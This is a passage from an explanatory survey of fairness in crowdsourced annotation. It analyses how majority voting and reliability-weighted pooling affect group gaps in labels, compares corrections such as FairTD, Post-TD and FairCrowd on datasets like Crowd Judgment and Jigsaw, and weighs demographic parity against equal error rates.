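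Majority voting pushes any rate above one half towards 100% and any rate below one half towards zero, so it can narrow the gap between two groups as well as widen it. If annotators say "yes" to 20% of one group and 10% of the other, a majority of five says "yes" to 5.8% and 0.9%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 5. But the first group was twice as likely as the second to receive the label before pooling, and is almost seven times as likely afterwards. A project that reports only the difference in percentage points would miss this increase.

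Singer and colleagues prove a limit on how large the gap can become. Let $q_r(s)$ be the share of items about group $s$ to which annotator $r$ says "yes", and let $V_s=\sum_r q_r(s)(1-q_r(s))$. Their bound for $n$ annotators is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{majority}} \le \frac{0.47}{\sqrt{\min(V_0,V_1)}}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\text{gap}_r.$$

In the example with five annotators, the individual gaps add up to 0.5 and the smaller $V$ is 1.2, so the bound is 21 points, close to the actual 18. The published formula is slightly too strict in general, because its proof leaves one annotator out of each $V$. If one annotator always says "yes", another always says "no" and a third decides every item, the pooled gap can exceed the published bound. Leaving one annotator out, as the proof does, raises the bound in the example to 24 points.

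If all annotators lean the same way, the upper bound on the gap grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$ until it reaches 100 points. Singer and colleagues conclude that majority voting in a small crowd is a "bias accumulator", but this goes further than their proof, which only limits how large the gap can be. For the 20% and 10% rates, the published bound is 35 points, while the actual gap is 5.

### What happens as the crowd grows

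Singer and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in the pooled labels approaches the gap in the true labels. If every annotator is right with probability $p$ above one half on every item, and errors are independent once the true label is known, then

$$\left|\text{gap}_{\text{majority}}-\text{gap}_{\text{true}}\right| \le 2\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{n}.$$

When annotators are 80% accurate, the gap in the pooled labels is within one point of the gap in the true labels once there are 25 annotators. This follows from the jury theorem's logic, because if almost every pooled label is right, the two gaps must be almost the same. A large crowd therefore removes bias that comes from mistakes but reproduces any difference in the true labels.

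Majority voting still converges on the correct labels when some annotators are bad, as long as enough good ones outweigh them on every kind of item. If the good annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others might always be wrong, the good ones must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. If the good ones are right only 60% of the time, they must make up more than 83%. A vote weighted by each annotator's known accuracy has a weaker requirement, because it can reverse the votes of people who are usually wrong. It converges as long as the crowd keeps gaining people whose answers are noticeably better or worse than chance.

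The two theorems are compatible, partly because the small-crowd theorem only sets an upper limit on the gap. That limit rises as annotators are added, but the gap can still settle down, as it does in the convergence theorem. The theorems also make different assumptions about annotators. The small-crowd proof treats labels as independent once the group is known, as if each annotator tossed a separate coin for every item about that group. The convergence theorem treats them as independent once the true label and the item's other features are known too, so annotators tend to agree about an item because they are all responding to the same truth.

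The table always starts from the same annotators, who say "yes" to 60% of one group and 50% of the other. In the middle column they are 80% accurate, which implies true "yes" rates of 66.7% and 50%.

| Annotators | Gap if labels are independent within each group | Gap if errors are independent given the truth | Gap if everyone gives identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
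| 5 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| 25 | 34.6 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| Very many | 50.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |

The effect of pooling therefore can't be predicted from the individual gaps alone. Both sets of assumptions can also hold at once. If every comment in two groups is truly toxic, and annotators recognise this 60% of the time in one group and 55% in the other, the gap in accuracy is 5 points with one annotator, 9 with five, 15 with 25 and almost zero with a thousand.

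Singer and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true labels had no gap between two groups and annotators were somewhat more accurate about one of them. They report that majority voting amplified bias with fewer than 15 annotators and converged with more. The convergence supports the theorem, but the amplification is less convincing. Half the true labels in each group were positive, so each simulated annotator said "yes" to half of each group on average and had no bias to amplify. The gaps in small crowds must have come from chance and from the rule that a tied vote counts as "yes".

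Real annotators may not meet the assumptions of either theorem. The 20 people who judged each defendant shared so many errors that adding more people might not have removed the exaggerated gap.

### Why removing biased annotators doesn't work

Lazier and colleagues found that individual annotators could be accurate and still have large gaps. In Crowd Judgment, annotators with 80–90% accuracy had an average gap of 36 points, compared with 46 for those with 60–70%. In the Jigsaw data, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, annotators with 80–90% accuracy had an average gap of 45 points, compared with 24 for those with 30–40%.

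When Lazier and colleagues removed annotators with large gaps, the pooled labels became less accurate, and some items lost all their labels. This is partly because a single annotator's gap is hard to measure. If someone judges 25 Black and 25 white defendants and says "yes" to each with a probability of one half, chance alone will produce a gap above 20 points about 12% of the time. Given the recorded reoffending rates, even someone who predicted every defendant correctly would exceed 20 points about 25% of the time. A strict limit would therefore remove many annotators who had done nothing wrong.

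Weighting annotators by their reliability doesn't solve the problem either. Lazier and colleagues compared majority voting with Dawid–Skene and Learning from Crowds, a similar method that estimates how well each annotator recognises each class.

| Data | Rule | Accuracy | Parity gap | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd Judgment | Majority vote | 65.8% | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| Crowd Judgment | Dawid–Skene | 66.3% | 18.3 | 13.6 |
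| Crowd Judgment | Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| Jigsaw | Majority vote | 92% | 60.7 | 1.6 |
| Jigsaw | Dawid–Skene | 93% | 63.6 | 5.1 |
| Jigsaw | Learning from Crowds | 95% | 64.0 | 6.0 |

The weighted methods were slightly more accurate and had slightly larger gaps. Nearly all of the 61-point gap on Jigsaw must already have been in the labels that Lazier and colleagues treated as true, because the majority's error rates for the two groups differed by only 1.6 points. An accurate crowd reproduced the gap, as the convergence theorem predicts.

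### Three ways to correct the labels

A project can set a limit on the gap and change the pooled labels until they meet it. Li, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers*, proposed methods that act before, during or after pooling. The one that acts during pooling, FairTD, describes annotator $i$'s label for item $j$ about group $s$ as

$$x_{ij} = y_j + b_i^{s} + \epsilon_{ij},$$

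where $y_j$ is the true label, $b_i^s$ is the annotator's bias towards that group, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random error. FairTD estimates each bias, corrects the labels of annotators who violate parity, and gives more weight to annotators with smaller random errors. It repeats this until the estimates settle and the pooled labels meet the limit. Li and colleagues found it the most accurate of their three methods, and in some settings it was more accurate than pooling without a fairness limit, because it also removed some poor answers. Singer and colleagues object that nobody has proved that the procedure converges, and that it assumes bell-shaped errors even though a label can only be 0 or 1.

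Post-TD changes labels after pooling. If 30 of 100 comments about one group and 20 of 100 about another are labeled "toxic", changing eight of the 30 to "not toxic" reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to 2. This works with any pooling rule, but because Post-TD uses only the final labels, it treats a 5–0 vote the same as a 3–2 vote. It may therefore overturn a unanimous decision and leave a close one unchanged.

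FairCrowd, which Singer and colleagues developed, uses the pooling rule's probabilities and changes the closest decisions first. Majority voting supplies the share of "yes" votes as its probability, and Dawid–Skene supplies its own estimate. Instead of labelling an item "yes" when this probability exceeds one half, FairCrowd uses a different threshold for each group:

$$\tau_1=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2\pi_1}, \qquad \tau_0=\frac12-\frac{\beta}{2\pi_0}.$$

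Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the two groups' shares of the items, and the method chooses $\beta$ to meet the limit with as few expected errors as possible. The threshold moves further for the smaller group, because changing one label shifts that group's rate more.

In the example with five annotators and rates of 60% and 50%, suppose the groups are the same size and the limit is 5 points. FairCrowd sets $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives thresholds of 60% and 40%. In the first group, items with 5–0 or 4–1 votes for "yes" keep that label. A 3–2 vote is exactly on the threshold, so the method keeps a random 62% of these items as "yes" and changes the rest to "no". The group's rate falls from 68% to 55%, compared with 50% for the other group. The method needs the random draw because five votes can produce only six shares of "yes" votes, and changing every 3–2 item to "no" would lower the rate too far.

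Either lowering one group's rate or raising the other's can produce parity. In this example, changing some 2–3 votes about the second group to "yes" would have been just as good by the method's own estimate of errors. For defendants, that choice could decide whether people in one group go free or more people in the other are held. FairCrowd also gives different labels to people with identical votes, sometimes because of their group and sometimes because of a random draw.

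### How well the corrections worked

Singer and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated labels and three real datasets, measuring accuracy with F1. FairCrowd did better than label flipping on the simulated labels and on the Crowd Judgment and Jigsaw datasets, especially when the limit was strict. Corrected majority voting kept about the same F1 score on Crowd Judgment however strict the limit was. It also matched or beat FairTD wherever the researchers could compare them, which suggests that FairTD's more complicated pooling adds little.

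That comparison covers only the simulated labels and Crowd Judgment. On Jigsaw and on Measuring Hate Speech, a set of 50,000 social media comments, FairTD had not finished after 30 hours, while FairCrowd and label flipping took less than two seconds. In the hate speech data, the two groups were comments that targeted people for their gender identity and comments that did not. Hateful comments were rare, the results varied more between test samples, and FairCrowd did only about as well as label flipping.

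On Jigsaw, majority voting beat the reliability-based rules, including one that calculated each annotator's accuracy from the true labels. Singer and colleagues suggest that weighting could add little because the annotators were already reliable, and that the weights were hard to estimate because annotators often labelled few comments. The median comment had four labels. The result conflicts with Lazier and colleagues' finding that Dawid–Skene was more accurate, but they used 14,000 comments and plain accuracy, while Singer and colleagues used 5,000 comments and F1. In the public Jigsaw data, each comment also has a score equal to the share of annotators who called it toxic. If the "true" labels came from those scores, majority voting had a built-in advantage.

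FairCrowd's accuracy also depends on whether close votes are the ones most likely to be wrong. In Crowd Judgment, Bansak found that the crowd was overconfident, with too many vote shares near 0% or 100%, and that defendants with a higher share of "yes" votes didn't always reoffend more often. If the probabilities are poor, FairCrowd can still meet the parity limit, but it will change more correct labels.

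### Correcting the classifier instead

Instead of correcting biased labels, a project could apply a fairness limit when it trains a classifier on them. Lazier and colleagues compared two standard methods that do this with FairTD, which corrects the labels. One of the two, Prejudice Remover, reduced bias while keeping accuracy high, and FairTD often matched or outperformed it, even under strict limits. These results support the conclusion that correcting the labels is at least as good and sometimes better, which is a milder claim than Lazier and colleagues' description of conventional corrections as ineffective.

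Correcting for biased labels after annotation is likely to fall short. Suppose annotators mistake harmless comments in one dialect for toxic ones. A classifier trained on their labels learns to associate the dialect with toxicity. A parity limit makes the classifier flag fewer comments from that group, but it doesn't identify which labels were wrong, so the classifier may stop flagging real abuse while still flagging harmless comments in the dialect. The biased labels also remain in the dataset for anyone else who uses it.

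Lazier and colleagues also found that, without any correction, classifiers trained on pooled labels were 2.6 to 7.6 points less accurate than those trained on the true labels. They conclude that the classifiers trained on pooled labels were also less fair, but the evidence is unclear. They report positive differences in parity gap of 4 to 7 points, calculated by subtracting the pooled-label model's score from the true-label model's. Those differences would mean that training on true labels produced the larger gaps.

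### Choosing annotators under a budget

Goel and Faltings try to prevent biased labels by controlling which annotators label which items. Their method first gives every annotator some items with known answers, covering both possible labels and both social groups. It uses the responses to estimate each annotator's error rates for each group, then chooses the probability of sending an item to each annotator. It sets these probabilities to maximise expected accuracy, with limits on the difference in error rates between groups, the average price per label, and the share of items that any one person receives.

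If the project collects one label per item, the error rates of the whole dataset are averages of the annotators' rates, weighted by $S_i$. An annotator who raises too many false alarms about Black defendants can therefore offset one who raises too many about white defendants, so the project doesn't have to dismiss either. This may not work if several annotators label each item and a majority decides. The method can be applied to new items without knowing the social group of the people they describe, which helps when the law forbids using that information or nobody recorded it.

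The researchers tested this on simulated answers for 6,150 defendants, based on the error rates of the 400 real annotators. No annotator could receive more than 1% of the items. When everyone charged the same price, the method was about as accurate as one that ignored fairness, and its error rates were more equal. When more accurate annotators tended to charge \$3 and the rest \$1, with an average budget of \$1.50, it was both more accurate and fairer.

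The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 400 annotators and 20 known items of each type per annotator, it allows the difference in error rates to exceed the limit by more than 100 points at 95% confidence, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing this excess to 5 points would take about 8,300 items of each type per annotator. Goel and Faltings also point out that equal error rates aren't enough, since a bad method could mislabel both groups equally often. They leave open what fairness should mean on subjective tasks, which have no true labels to measure errors against.

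### When the groups really differ

The main objection to demographic parity is that equal rates can require wrong labels. If perfect labels would mark 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants as reoffenders, a project that limits the gap to 2 points has to mislabel about 10% of one group or spread the errors across both. Annotators who treat both groups the same can also exceed the limit. In an example from Singer and colleagues, an annotator says "yes" to 80% of one kind of item and 20% of another, whichever group the item is about. If the first kind makes up three quarters of one group's items and one quarter of the other's, the annotator says "yes" to 65% of the first group's items and 35% of the second's.

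Equal error rates avoid this problem, but they can make the same label less reliable for one group than for the other. Suppose labels catch 70% of people who reoffend and wrongly flag 30% of those who don't, in both groups. With the reoffending rates above, a "will reoffend" label would be right for 71% of the Black defendants who receive it and only 60% of the white ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) examines COMPAS, software that US courts use to score the risk of reoffending. It shows that if a score predicts equally well for both groups but the groups reoffend at different rates, the error rates will differ. *Bias in the Machine?* concludes that the dispute over COMPAS is about which idea of fairness should govern decisions about people's liberty, and that no technical adjustment can satisfy both ideas.

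An advantage of demographic parity is that a project can measure it without true labels, while the other criteria require the answers that the project hired annotators to find. Even recorded answers may be biased. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* points out that reoffending records count only people whom the authorities caught and chose to convict. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the 12-point difference reflects policing. Parity doesn't rely on those records, but it also treats any real difference between the groups as bias. If a project has true labels it trusts for a random sample of items, it could instead set the limit near the gap between the groups in that sample.

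### Parity without anyone's viewpoint

Labels can meet the parity criterion without reflecting what any annotator thinks. A project that labelled every comment "not toxic" would have no gap between groups, but it would overrule every annotator who chose "toxic". Labelling a random 20% of each group's comments "toxic" would also give equal rates on average, without using the votes.

The corrections use the votes but don't take into account who cast them. Suppose FairCrowd sets the threshold at 65% for comments about migrants and 35% for comments about pensioners. The comment that four of the ten annotators called toxic would stay "not toxic" if it were about migrants and become "toxic" if it were about pensioners, even though everyone in Group B called it toxic in both cases.
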